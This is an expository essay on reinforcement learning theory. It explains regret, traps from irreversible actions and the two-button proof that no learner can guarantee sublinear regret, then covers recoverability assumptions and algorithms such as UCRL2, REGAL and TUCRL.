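# Why no learner can guarantee vanishing regret when some mistakes are irreversible

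## Environments, regret and what it means to learn

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by acting and receiving rewards. Theorists judge a learner by its regret, the reward it loses because it did not know its environment in advance. They have proved that in many settings a well-designed learner's regret, averaged over time, shrinks towards zero. Most of these proofs rely on an assumption that rules out permanent mistakes. No learner can guarantee vanishing average regret when a single action can permanently cut off reward and nothing identifies that action in advance.

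Eating a wild mushroom is an everyday action of this kind. *Amanita Species Mushroom Poisonings* (Brandecker, Hayman and colleagues, 2026) describes an outbreak in northern California between November 2025 and March 2026. Thirty-nine people fell ill after eating foraged mushrooms suspected of containing amatoxins, poisons that attack the liver. Four of them died and three needed a liver transplant. Toxic and edible *Amanita* species are hard to tell apart by eye, cooking does not destroy amatoxins, and the first symptoms often come more than six hours after the meal. One of the dead, a 49-year-old man, had eaten similar mushrooms in Mexico. What he had learned there did not hold in California, and he had no chance to learn from the mistake. A forager who refuses every wild mushroom avoids this risk but never eats a good one.

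### The learner and its environment

Theorists model such cases as a sequence of steps. At each step the learner takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, usually a number between 0 and 1. The history is the record of everything so far. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, define an *environment* as a function that takes the history and the latest action and gives a probability for each possible observation and reward. The learner follows a *policy*, a function that takes the history and gives a probability for each action. An environment can depend on the whole history, so an action may affect rewards much later. For example, eating a mushroom at step 3 may lower every reward from step 40 onwards.

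Most theorems concern a simpler kind of environment, the *Markov decision process* (MDP), in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. To specify an MDP, we list the states, the actions, the starting state, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and the reward r(s, a). In a board game whose position contains everything that matters, the position is the state, and how the players reached it makes no difference. An MDP can still include permanent damage, since "poisoned" can be a state.

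We also have to decide how much of the future counts. The simplest choice is to add up the rewards over the first T steps, where T is called the *horizon*. The usual alternative is to let the process run forever and weight a reward n steps ahead by γⁿ, where the *discount factor* γ is slightly below 1. These weights add up to 1/(1−γ), which plays the role of T. A discount factor of 0.99 therefore corresponds to about 100 steps, and 0.9999 to about 10,000, so moving γ closer to 1 lengthens the horizon. The correspondence is rough because the weights fade gradually. With γ = 0.99, about 37 per cent of the total weight lies beyond step 100.

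### Regret

Imagine someone who knows exactly which environment the learner is in. The best policy for that person is the *informed optimal policy*. It is not clairvoyant. If a coin decides the reward, the informed person knows the odds and still cannot say how the coin will land. The *regret* of a policy π in an environment μ over T steps is the difference between two expected totals:

Regret_T(π, μ) = max over π′ of E[r₁ + … + r_T | π′ acts in μ] − E[r₁ + … + r_T | π acts in μ]

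Both totals start at the first step. *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell, 2025) makes this explicit for a close variant that compares the learner with a mentor who need not be optimal. The learner and the mentor run separately for T steps from the same starting state. This matters when mistakes can last, because a learner that ruins its position at step 5 is still compared with a separate run in which that never happened, rather than with the best anyone could do from the ruined position.

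A learner that does not know its environment will sometimes choose the worse action, if only to find out that it is worse, so nobody can reasonably demand zero regret. Theorists instead formalise learning as *sublinear* regret, which means that Regret_T divided by T goes to zero as the horizon T grows. The average loss per step from not knowing the environment then becomes negligible.

Take T = 10,000, and suppose that the informed optimal policy earns 0.9 per step. A learner with regret of 100 loses 0.01 per step and averages 0.89. A learner with regret of 5,000 loses 0.5 per step and averages 0.4. One horizon on its own proves nothing, however, since the definition concerns growth. If the regret of 100 grows like the square root of T, then at a horizon of a million steps it has reached only 1,000, or 0.001 per step. If the regret of 5,000 grows like T/2, it has reached 500,000, and the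 learner is still giving up 0.5 per step after a hundred times as much experience. In any ordinary sense of the word, it has not learned. (Sublinearity is a modest demand in another respect, because it sets no date by which the loss has to be small.)

For discounted rewards, Kosoy (2019) multiplies the discounted total by 1−γ in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, so that it lies between 0 and 1. Regret on this scale is already a loss per step, and learning means that it goes to zero as γ approaches 1.

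### Why a learner can try everything in a bandit

The standard example of a problem that a learner can solve in this sense is the *multi-armed bandit*, named after the slot machine. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes a learner with K actions, or arms, and T rounds. Each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution that the learner does not know, and the learner sees only the reward of the arm it chose. A news site picking a headline for each visitor is in roughly this position, as is a shop trying out prices for an app. The learner faces the same choice every round, whatever it did before, so a dull headline loses the site only one click.

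A crude strategy is to try every arm a set number of times and then stay with the one that did best. Suppose a learner has 10,000 rounds and two arms, one that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and another that does so with probability 0.4. If the learner pulls each arm 100 times, it loses an expected 0.2 on each pull of the worse arm, or 20 in total. The worse arm has about a 1 in 500 chance of looking better after the trial, and choosing it would lose an expected 0.2 in each of the remaining 9,800 rounds, which adds about 4 to the expected loss. Total expected regret is therefore about 24. The loss from the trial is fixed, so averaged over all rounds it shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

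In practice the learner does not know how far apart the arms are, so it has to choose N, the number of trials per arm, for the worst case. Trying K arms N times each adds at most KN to the regret. An average over N pulls is typically off by something like 1/√N, so the arm the learner settles on may be worse than the best by about that much in every later round, adding roughly T/√N in total. A larger N increases the regret from the trials but improves the final choice. For a fixed number of arms, the two sources of regret balance when N is about T^(2/3), and regret is then of order T^(2/3), ignoring a logarithmic factor. For T = 10,000 this is about 460, and for a million rounds it is 10,000, so the regret per round falls from 0.046 to 0.01. Algorithms that shift towards the better arm as evidence comes in can reduce regret further, but in the worst case to no lower than order √(KT), as Leike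 and colleagues note.

Learning in the bandit depends both on the choice coming back and on a limit to how much one pull can lose. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, identify bounded rewards as the assumption that makes it safe to try everything, and then remove it. In their model, the agent sees an input each round and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits, for a reward of at most 1 that can be arbitrarily negative. The reward for committing can change only at a limited rate as inputs move away from familiar ones, but it can fall without limit. If very unfamiliar inputs are common enough that the average distance from familiar inputs is infinite, there is a reward function for which any algorithm that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret.

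### Traps

In an MDP, a mistake can be disastrous even if every reward lies between 0 and 1, because actions also affect which states come next. Loosely, a *trap* is a situation from which even the informed optimal policy can no longer recover the long-run reward that was available before. In Kosoy's minimal example, the learner starts in state s₁ and receives 1 per step for as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it moves to state s₂ and receives 0 forever, whatever it does. A learner that takes b at step 10 of 10,000 has a regret of 9,990. In a bandit with the same two payoffs, the same mistake would have added only 1 to its regret.

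The exact definition works through the value of actions. Let V(s, γ) be the greatest discounted reward that any policy can obtain from state s, on the scale from 0 to 1, and let R(s) be the reward for being in s. The value of taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards is

Q(s, a, γ) = (1−γ)·R(s) + γ·E[V(next state, γ)]

As γ approaches 1, any finite stretch of time counts for less and less. An action is safe in s if its value in this limit is the highest available there. Every other action leads into a trap, meaning that it loses long-run value.

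In the example, staying with a is worth 1 for every γ. Taking b is worth (1−γ)·1 + γ·0 = 1−γ, which goes to 0 as γ goes to 1, so b is unsafe. Another action, c, could send the learner to a waiting room for 100 steps with no reward and then return it to s₁. Its value is (1−γ) + γ¹⁰¹, which goes to 1. The detour only wastes time, so c is safe under Kosoy's definition.

A state is a trap only if someone with better knowledge would have avoided it, so a state that everyone must end in is not a trap. If a machine wears out after a certain time no matter how its operator treats it, it wears out under the informed optimal policy too, and the operator therefore has no regret about it. All actions have the same limiting value, so all of them are safe.

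The essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* uses the word "trap" for an action with irrevocable consequences, and names death as the most notable trap in the real world. The limiting definition handles death awkwardly, because everyone eventually dies. If reward stops at death, a forager's long-run value in the limit is zero whether or not it eats the poisonous mushroom, so the definition counts eating it as safe. Fixing a horizon, say forty years, solves this, because eating the mushroom then destroys nearly all the attainable value. At a fixed horizon, however, no sharp line separates traps from ordinary mistakes. The 100-step detour loses about 63 per cent of the attainable value when γ is 0.99 and about 1 per cent when γ is 0.9999. Being a trap is then a matter of degree, measured by the share of value that an action destroys. The limit is a convenience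 for proving theorems, much as computer scientists study how an algorithm's running time grows although they only run it on finite inputs.

### A guarantee for one environment and for a whole class

A learner that already knows where the traps are can avoid them. For any single environment, the informed optimal policy has zero regret. In Kosoy's example, that policy is "always take a". This kind of guarantee is trivial because the policy is chosen with full knowledge of the environment, which leaves the learner nothing to learn.

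A guarantee is meaningful only when one learner must do well in every environment it might be in. The set of these environments is the *environment class*, and a larger class means that the learner knows less at the start. A class is *learnable* if there is a policy π_T for each horizon T, chosen without knowing the true environment, such that Regret_T(π_T, μ)/T goes to zero as T grows for every environment μ in the class. The policy may depend on the horizon, just as the bandit strategy above depends on the number of trials. Plaut and colleagues require slightly more, that the *worst* regret in the class be sublinear in T, which rules out classes whose members can take arbitrarily long to learn. For a finite class, the two requirements are equivalent.

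The class of all K-armed bandits with rewards between 0 and 1 is learnable, but very general classes of environments are not. Leike and colleagues explain that this is because the learner can get caught in a trap. Even a class of two environments can be unlearnable. Kosoy pairs the example above with a copy in which a and b are swapped, and no learner has sublinear regret in both.

Theorists have responded in five ways. The most common is to assume that every mistake can be repaired, for instance because the environment resets at intervals or because the learner can get from any state to any other. Another is to measure regret only against what was still possible from the state the learner had reached. A third is to average regret over environments, weighting each by a probability assigned in advance, called its prior probability. A fourth is to give each environment its own guarantee, which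 may be weaker where the prior probability is lower. The fifth is to let the learner ask an adviser who can tell which actions are safe.

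## The proof that irreversible actions force linear regret

The impossibility result behind all five responses has a short proof. Suppose a learner has two buttons, A and B, and its first press permanently fixes its reward. One button gives a reward of 1 on that step and every later step, and the other gives 0 forever, whatever the learner does afterwards. The good button is A in environment μ_A and B in environment μ_B. The two environments are otherwise identical, and the learner does not know which one it is in.

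Someone who knows the environment presses the right button and earns T over T steps. The learner has to press before it has observed anything, so it presses A with the same probability p in both environments. In μ_A it earns T with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its regret is (1−p)T. In μ_B its regret is pT. These two regrets add up to T for every p, so the larger is at least T/2.

The bound holds at every horizon T, even if the learner chooses a different policy for each one, because p may change with T but the two regrets always sum to T. Randomising can at best halve the worst-case regret. A learner that always presses A has no regret in μ_A and a regret of T in μ_B, while one that tosses a fair coin has a regret of T/2 in both, which is the lowest possible worst-case regret. This is an average of 0.5 per step at every horizon.

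Rewards of 0 and 1 keep the arithmetic simple, but the proof works for any lasting difference in reward. If the bad button leads to 0.9 per step instead of 0, the regrets are (1−p)T/10 and pT/10, and the larger is at least T/20.

### A safe alternative, more buttons and discounting

The learner might do better if it could wait instead of pressing a button, like the forager who leaves every wild mushroom alone. Suppose a third action, C, gives a reward of 1/2 per step and keeps both buttons available, so the learner can wait for any number of steps.

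Suppose the learner first presses a button at step t. By then it has earned (t−1)/2 in either environment. The press is right in one environment, where the learner earns 1 on each of the remaining T−t+1 steps, and wrong in the other, where it earns nothing more. Its rewards in the two environments add up to (t−1) + (T−t+1) = T. If it never presses, it earns T/2 in each, which also adds up to T. Until it presses, it sees the same things in both environments, so the probabilities of when it presses and which button it chooses are the same in both. Its expected rewards in the two environments therefore add up to T, however it mixes waiting and pressing. The informed optimal policy earns T in each environment, so the learner's two regrets add up to 2T − T = T, and the larger is at least T/2, as before.

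A better safe action lowers the bound but leaves it linear in T. If C gives reward c per step, with c above 1/2, then waiting forever beats gambling on a button, and the worst-case regret is (1−c)T. For c = 0.9 that is T/10. The regret is zero only if c = 1, in which case the buttons offer no gain over waiting.

The lower bound on regret rises with the number of buttons. Suppose there are K buttons and exactly one of them is good, which gives K possible environments. The learner's probabilities of choosing each button for its first press add up to at most 1, so at least one button has probability 1/K or less of being pressed first. In the environment where that button is the good one, the learner's regret is at least (1−1/K)T. This is 0.9T with ten buttons and 0.99T with a hundred.

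Regret can stay bounded when the learner can retry. In an example from *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007), one of N possible outputs earns a reward of 1 every time the learner produces it, and all the others earn 0. A learner that tries the outputs one after another makes at most N−1 errors and is right from then on. No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer errors. With 100 outputs and 10,000 steps, trying them in turn gives a regret of at most 99. If the learner instead has 100 buttons and a single irrevocable press, the worst-case regret over the same number of steps is at least 9,900.

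Discounting does not help the learner. On Kosoy's scale from 0 to 1, the right button is worth 1 and the wrong one 0 for every discount factor γ. The regrets are therefore 1−p and p, and the larger is at least 1/2 even as γ approaches 1.

In both environments that Kosoy describes, the learner starts in a good state and can lose it. Action a keeps the learner in that state in the first environment but ends all reward in the second. Let p be the probability that the learner takes a on the first step. The reward on that step is 1 either way, so the learner's regret is at least (1−p)(T−1) in the first environment and at least p(T−1) in the second. These bounds sum to T−1, so the larger is at least (T−1)/2. In the discounted version, it is at least γ/2, which tends to 1/2 as γ approaches 1.

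In this version, the learner cannot avoid the problem by doing nothing. It already receives the maximum reward and only has to keep it, but it does not know which action will do that. It must take some action at every step, and "doing nothing" is one more action whose effects it would have to know.

### Every class that contains such a pair

No learner can guarantee sublinear regret over a class that contains both μ_A and μ_B, because it would need sublinear regret in both environments, which is impossible. Enlarging the class does not help, because it would still contain both.

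Someone who wants to assume as little as possible about the world might ask for a learner that succeeds in every *computable* environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a program can calculate. μ_A and μ_B are both computable, since a program of a few lines can calculate the probabilities of each. The class of all computable environments therefore contains both and is not learnable.

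No policy has sublinear regret throughout the class, so neither does AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI gives every computable environment a prior weight that halves with each additional bit in the shortest program for it. It updates these weights by Bayes' rule as observations come in and always takes the action with the highest expected reward under the resulting mixture. Whichever button it presses first, there is a simple computable environment in which that press forfeits all later reward. AIXI's preference for simple environments does not determine which button it presses, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Swapping the names of the two buttons in the language produces a version of AIXI that presses the other one.

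When a Bayes-optimal policy, the one with the highest expected reward under the prior, fails to achieve sublinear regret, the cause is the class of environments rather than the Bayesian approach, as Hutter showed in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002). He calls a policy self-optimizing if its average reward converges to the best attainable average in every environment of the class, which amounts to sublinear regret. If any policy is self-optimizing for a class, then so is the Bayes-optimal policy, provided that the prior gives every environment some weight.

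The Bayes-optimal policy has the lowest prior-weighted average regret of all policies. If another policy's regret per step goes to zero in every environment, then so does its weighted average, and so does the Bayes-optimal policy's average, which is no higher. Because the weights are fixed and positive and regret is non-negative, the Bayes-optimal policy's regret per step must then also go to zero in every environment. So if AIXI, which is Bayes-optimal, does not achieve vanishing regret in every environment of a class, no other agent can.

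### The history of the argument

Hutter published the argument in a 2000 technical report, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. He asked whether some policy, fixed without knowledge of the environment, could match every other policy in every environment, up to terms that grow more slowly than T. Something close to this is possible in sequence prediction, where the sequence continues in the same way whatever the predictor guesses, and the complexity of its source limits how many extra errors a universal predictor makes. Hutter's example, in which the first action leads either to heaven or to hell, shows that this result does not extend to agents whose actions change what happens next. He considered only deterministic policies, so in his version the loss in one of the two environments is total.

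Hutter included the argument in section 5.3.2 of his 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, and the original version later reappeared almost word for word in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. Leike and colleagues cite the book when they state that worst-case regret is linear in general classes of environments. Leike also uses the result in his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), where he compares standards of optimality for general agents. He rejects sublinear regret as a standard for environments in general but keeps it for those in which the agent can recover from its mistakes.

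Kosoy used her 2019 version to argue that the standard guarantees do not cover jobs such as surgery or flying a spaceship when no simulation captures everything that can go wrong. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) draws the two-button problem as a diagram called "Heaven or Hell". It describes the dilemma in terms of a single untried action, which the agent cannot neglect because it might lead to paradise and cannot risk because it might lead to disaster.

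The same construction has since appeared in control theory. In *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, Wang and Si (2026) study a controller designed to earn a good long-run average reward under whichever transition rules in a set are the true ones. They prove that any policy with sublinear regret for the whole set achieves the best possible worst case, but that such a policy need not exist. Their example has a starting state, two final states worth 1 and 0 per step, and two actions whose effects are swapped between the two possible transition rules. If b is the probability of the less likely first action, the worst-case regret per step tends to 1−b, which is at least 1/2 and corresponds to the larger of p and 1−p in the two-button proof.

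### What drives the proof

The proof requires two facts about the pair of environments: a wrong press permanently reduces the learner's reward, and the learner has no safe way to find out which press is wrong.

Without irreversible actions, the learner can experiment. In the bandit and in Hutter's example with N outputs, it knows just as little at the start, but it loses only one step's reward per error.

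Repeated visits to a state help a learner only if they bring information or if the learner can undo what it tries. A learner with a safe third action can return to the same choice thousands of times and learn nothing. Wang and Si attribute the failure in their example to the controller visiting the deciding state only once, which gives it no opportunity to learn the right action there. This explains their example but not the general case. Their remedy ensures that the controller can undo what it tries, by requiring that it can get from any state that matters in the long run to any other.

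The second fact is necessary too. If we add a harmless test that takes one step, gives no reward and reveals which button is good, the learner can test first, then press the right button and earn T−1. Its regret is then 1 in both environments at every horizon. This makes the class learnable, even though the wrong button is still an irreversible trap in each environment.

Regret can stay low even if the test is unreliable. Suppose the test identifies the right button only three times in four, with independent errors. The learner runs it n times and presses the button that came up more often. By Hoeffding's inequality, the majority is wrong with probability at most exp(−n/8). Regret is then at most n + T·exp(−n/8), where the first term is the time spent testing and the second bounds the expected loss from a wrong press. With T = 10,000 and 74 tests, this total is about 75. In general, about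 8·ln T tests are enough, so regret grows only with the logarithm of the horizon.

The test must be safe. If each test has a 1 in 100 chance of sending the learner to the bad state permanently, the expected loss from a single test is T/100. This is fifty times smaller than the expected loss from a coin toss, but still linear in T. Asking an adviser who knows the right button serves as a harmless test, though a learner that keeps meeting new buttons may have to keep asking.

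Both facts also apply to settings without machines. A player in a repeated game faces the same problem if one of two opening moves will make the opponent never cooperate again and the player does not know which move it is.

### Slow recovery from a mistake

So far, mistakes have either been permanent or lasted one step. Most real mistakes lie in between, and we can cover them with a small change to the example. Suppose a learner in the bad state returns to the buttons with probability e on each step. By then it knows which button to press, so it loses nothing further.

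After a wrong first press, the learner is still without reward at step t with probability (1−e)^(t−1). Adding this up over T steps gives the expected number of steps it loses:

L = (1 − (1−e)^T) / e

In at least one of the two environments, the learner's first press is wrong with probability at least 1/2, so its worst-case regret is at least L/2 and need not exceed L. L is at most min(T, 1/e) and at least 63 per cent of it, so worst-case regret is of the order of min(T, 1/e). The table gives L as a share of the horizon.

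| Probability of escape per step | T = 100 | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 63% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.0001 | 99.5% | 63% | 1% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For any fixed escape probability e above zero, regret stops growing once the horizon is much longer than 1/e, and the pair is learnable. If e = 0, regret keeps growing for as long as the horizon does. Over 100 steps, however, e = 0.0001 is hardly better than e = 0.

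Not knowing e creates a further difficulty for the learner. Take the class that contains one pair of environments for each of e = 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Every mistake in this class is repairable. A learner that presses A and, if that was wrong, waits for its escape and then presses B has a regret of at most 1/e in every member, so the class is learnable in the sense defined earlier. Yet for any given T, the class also contains pairs whose recovery times are much longer than T, and in one of those the regret is close to T/2 or more. No single sublinear bound covers the whole class, because the class has no limit on how long a repair can take.

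### What the proof leaves open

The bound applies to the worse of two environments, so a learner can still perform perfectly in the one it is actually in. A learner that presses A has no regret if A is the good button, and someone with good reason to believe that A is good should build that learner. The theorem rules out only a policy that succeeds in both environments. A person or machine that has done well in a world full of irreversible choices is therefore not a counterexample, since it may have been lucky or started with the right assumptions.

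Assumptions of this kind are what any way round the result has to supply. Kosoy concludes that nobody can overcome the problem without prior knowledge of the environment. She does not consider this a strong requirement, because for any task that a person can perform, somebody already has the knowledge, and the difficulty is getting it into the algorithm. In the two-button problem, a label reading "do not press" would be enough if the learner could rely on it. Relying on it means leaving out of the class every environment in which the label is wrong. (If instead a fair coin tossed inside a single environment decided which button was good, the informed optimal policy would have to guess as well, and the learner would have no regret.)

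More computing power does not get around the proof, because the proof places no limit on what the learner can compute. It applies even to AIXI, which is uncomputable, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* ignores computational limits throughout and still finds sublinear regret impossible in general. A learner with unlimited computing power could simulate both environments perfectly and know what each button does in each of them, but it still would not know which environment it was in. Extra computation helps when the observations contain a clue that is hard to extract, such as a pattern of wear on the buttons that only careful analysis would reveal. The learner can then safely tell the environments apart, and the proof no longer applies.

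## Assuming that every mistake can be repaired

The two-button proof fails if the learner can undo a wrong press. Most reinforcement learning theory therefore covers only environments where the learner can recover from anything it does.

In many engineered systems, every mistake can be repaired. A video game restarts after a loss, a simulated robot returns to its starting pose, and a warehouse that ordered too little stock can order more next week. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018) point out in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* that standard test problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, driving a taxi around a grid or playing Atari games, all have resets that bring the learner back. The learner doesn't need an outside reset if it can steer itself back to where it was. Under this one assumption, theorists obtain guarantees with explicit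 constants that apply to every such environment and are close to the best any algorithm can achieve.

### Communicating environments and the diameter

An MDP is *communicating* if, for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second. The policy may differ from pair to pair, and a bad policy may never reach the second state. This condition is much weaker than ergodicity, which requires every policy to eventually visit every state.

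Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure how easily a learner can move around by the *diameter*:

D = max over s ≠ s′ of min over π of E[number of steps π takes to get from s to s′]

An MDP with finitely many states is communicating exactly when D is finite. In Kosoy's example, no policy leads from the worthless state s₂ back to s₁, so D is infinite. If the learner could escape from s₂ with probability 0.001 per step, returning to s₁ would take 1,000 steps on average and D would be 1,000.

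A *weakly communicating* MDP may also contain states that the learner leaves for good no matter what it does, such as those in a machine's warm-up phase. The learner cannot do lasting damage there, because every policy ends up in the same communicating set.

In both kinds of MDP, the best attainable long-run average reward, ρ*, is the same from every state. No action can lower it, so there are no traps. This literature therefore defines regret as Tρ* minus the reward the learner collects. In a communicating MDP, the expected value of this quantity differs from the regret defined earlier by at most order D, which does not grow with T.

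### How UCRL2 learns

UCRL2, the algorithm that Jaksch and colleagues introduced, needs to know only the number of states S, the number of actions A and an acceptable probability of failure δ. It works in episodes of varying length, each with four steps:

1. For each action in each state, compute the average reward so far and the frequency of each next state.
2. Put a margin of error around these estimates. After N trials of an action in a state, by time t, the margin for the mean reward is √(7·log(2SAt/δ)/(2N)). The margin for the next-state probabilities, adding up the absolute errors over all next states, is √(14·S·log(2At/δ)/N). Every MDP within these margins counts as plausible.
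3. Find the plausible MDP with the highest attainable average reward, up to a small tolerance, and a policy that is nearly optimal for it. To do this, the algorithm shifts as much probability as the margins allow towards the most valuable next state and takes it from the least valuable ones.
4. Follow that policy until some action has occurred in some state as often during this episode as in all earlier episodes together. Then start again from step 1.

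The stopping rule keeps policy changes rare. With five states and two actions, the algorithm runs fewer than 300 episodes in a billion steps.

Step 3 follows a principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty. As long as the true MDP is among the plausible ones, the average reward in the chosen model is at least about as high as the true optimum. If the policy earns that much, the learner has no regret. If it earns less, some estimate was too favourable, and the learner has gathered data about the actions it misjudged. The margins for those actions then shrink, so the learner cannot keep making the same mistake.

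The diameter enters the proof through the cost of misjudging where an action leads. In the chosen model, the values of two states differ by at most D, because a learner in the worse state could travel to the better one in D steps on average and would miss at most 1 unit of reward on each. If the errors in the next-state probabilities add up to d, they therefore cost at most dD/2 per step. These errors shrink like √(S/N), and adding up 1/√N over all visits to the SA pairs of state and action gives a total of order √(SAT). Multiplying D·√S by √(SAT) gives DS√(AT). With the constants and the logarithm filled in, Jaksch and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1−δ, from any starting state and for every T > 1,

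regret ≤ 34·D·S·√(A·T·log(T/δ))

The right-hand side grows more slowly than T, so the class of communicating MDPs with given finite sets of states and actions is learnable. *Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013) highlights that UCRL2 never uses the value of D. A version that restarts on a fixed schedule also has regret of order T^(2/3) in an MDP whose rules change a limited number of times, provided the diameter stays bounded throughout.

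### What the bound is worth

The table gives the bound on the average loss per step for a small problem with five states, two actions and δ = 0.05. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no learner can lose more than 1 per step, and a bound above 1 gives no information.

| Diameter | T = 1 billion | T = 100 billion | T = 10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.020 | 0.0022 |
| 50 | empty | 0.20 | 0.022 |
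| 500 | empty | empty | 0.22 |

Even with a diameter D of 5, the bound gives no useful guarantee for the first 29 million steps. The number of steps needed to reach a given loss per step grows roughly with the square of D, so a tenfold increase in D requires about a hundred times as many steps. If D is infinite, the bound gives no useful guarantee for any number of steps.

Some of this weakness comes from the proof technique. Jaksch and colleagues also show that every algorithm has an expected regret of at least 0.015·√(DSAT) in some MDP with diameter D, once S, A, D and T are large enough. With ten states, ten actions and a diameter of 20, this lower bound is only about 0.00002 per step over a billion steps, while the upper bound still exceeds the largest possible loss.

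Some dependence on D is unavoidable. When T equals DSA, the lower bound is 1.5 per cent of T, so for any long enough horizon there is a communicating MDP, with a diameter of about T/(SA), in which the learner loses at least that share. An engineer who wants a date by which the loss will be small therefore has to know roughly how long the slowest repair takes, as with the button pairs whose recovery times had no limit.

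### Replacing the diameter by the span

The diameter is often too pessimistic, because it takes into account journeys that no sensible learner would make. For example, a learner might move between two rooms, one with a reward of 1 per step and the other with a reward of 0.99. In either room it can stay or try to leave, and each attempt to leave succeeds with probability 0.001. The diameter is 1,000, but a learner that starts in the worse room and keeps trying to leave loses only 0.01 per step for about 1,000 steps, or about 10 in total.

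This figure of 10 is the *bias span*. The bias of a state measures how much more total reward an optimal learner expects from starting there than from starting elsewhere, and the span is the difference between the highest and lowest bias. Bartlett and Tewari (2012) prove in *REGAL* that the span never exceeds the diameter when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The two-room case is a variant of their example, in which there is no way back from the better room. The diameter in their example is therefore infinite, but the span is still finite, and the irreversible move does no harm because it leads to the better room.

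REGAL chooses among plausible MDPs as UCRL2 does, but subtracts a penalty proportional to the span from the average reward. It therefore passes over models in which a highly rewarding but distant state would justify a very long search. The right penalty depends on visit counts that the learner does not know in advance, so Bartlett and Tewari also give a usable version that takes an upper limit H on the span as an input and ignores every model whose span exceeds H. Its regret is of order H·S·√(AT·log(AT/δ)) in any weakly communicating MDP. In the two rooms, H can be 10, while the corresponding factor in UCRL2's bound is 1,000.

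The designer has to supply H, and the guarantee no longer holds if the true span is larger than H. Bartlett and Tewari proposed a third version that doesn't need H, but Fruit and colleagues later found a major flaw in its proof.

### States that nobody can reach

Optimism causes trouble when the list of states includes unreachable ones. In the taxi problem, a state combines the taxi's position, the passenger's position and the destination, which gives 500 combinations. The taxi can never reach 100 of them. Because UCRL2 has no data on these states, it assumes they give the highest possible reward and keeps trying to reach them. In simulations by Fruit and colleagues, its regret grew linearly.

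The paper's own algorithm, TUCRL, separates the states it has visited from those it has not. If by step t it has tried an action in some state more than about √(t/(SA)) times without reaching an unvisited state, it treats transitions from that state and action to unvisited states as impossible for the time being. With five states and two actions, the threshold is 100 trials at step 100,000 and 316 at step one million. Because the threshold rises, the algorithm occasionally reconsiders transitions it had ruled out, in case they are only rare. Its regret grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors, and depends on the diameter of only the reachable part of the MDP. In the taxi simulations, it learned despite the impossible states.

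Fruit and colleagues describe TUCRL as suitable for any finite MDP and as needing no prior knowledge. Taken literally, this would contradict the two-button proof. The explanation lies in their assumption about the starting state: the learner must be able to return to it from every state that it can reach. In the two-button problem the learner leaves the starting state on its first press and can never go back, so the theorem does not apply. TUCRL copes with doors that are painted on the wall, but not with doors that lock behind the learner. (The authors leave open even the harmless case of a start in a warm-up state that every policy leaves for good.)

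They also show that not knowing which states are reachable limits how well a learner can do. In their example, the learner can settle for an average reward of 1/2 or keep trying an action that leads to another state with an unknown probability ε. The best long-run average is 1 if ε is positive, but only 1/2 if ε is zero, because the other state is then out of reach. No algorithm can both keep regret growing only logarithmically when ε is zero and learn within a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε for every positive ε.

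The reason is that logarithmic regret allows too few attempts. Suppose ε is 0.01, so the learner needs about 100 attempts to get through. If it makes about √T attempts in T steps, it gets through by step 10,000, but if it makes only about ln T attempts, it needs e¹⁰⁰ steps, a number with 44 digits. Fruit and colleagues conclude that an algorithm should accept regret of order √T here, which seems right if it has to be useful within a finite time.

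### Recoverability beyond Markov decision processes

Diameter and span depend on a finite list of states. Leike and colleagues extend the idea to environments that may depend on the whole history. Let V*(h) be the greatest discounted value still attainable after history h, on a scale from 0 to 1. An environment is *recoverable* if

sup over π of | E[V*(h) after t−1 steps of the optimal policy] − E[V*(h) after t−1 steps of π] | → 0 as t → ∞

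Under this assumption, someone who has behaved as badly as possible and then switches to the optimal policy can still obtain nearly as much reward as someone who followed that policy from the start. The two-button environments violate the assumption because a wrong press leaves a permanent difference of 1.

Their theorem concerns learners that eventually act as well as possible from the position they have reached. In a recoverable environment, any such learner has sublinear regret, under mild conditions on the discounting. The learner's value approaches the best value attainable from its position, and recoverability makes that value approach the one available to a learner that never made a mistake. The gap between the learner and one that made no mistakes therefore vanishes, and a further lemma extends the result from discounted to undiscounted reward. Unlike the UCRL2 bound, the theorem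 gives no rate, so an engineer cannot use it to estimate how long learning will take.

Whether an environment is recoverable depends heavily on how the learner discounts the future. The *effective horizon* at time t is the number of further steps that carry all but a small share of the remaining weight. With a constant discount factor of 0.99 and a share of 1 per cent, it is always 459 steps. A learner that spends 100 steps without reward repairing a mistake then loses 63 per cent of the attainable value, whether it is at step 10 or step 1 million. Because this loss does not shrink over time, the environment is not recoverable, even though the mistake can be fully repaired.

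A growing horizon solves this problem. Leike and colleagues give the example of weights e^(−√t)/√t. With these weights, the effective horizon, measured the same way, is about 940 steps at t = 10,000 and about 9,200 at t = 1,000,000. The 100-step repair loses 39 per cent of the value at t = 10,000, 5 per cent at t = 1,000,000 and 0.5 per cent at t = 100,000,000. Under any discounting with a growing horizon, every weakly communicating environment with finitely many states is recoverable, even if the learner observes its state only partially.

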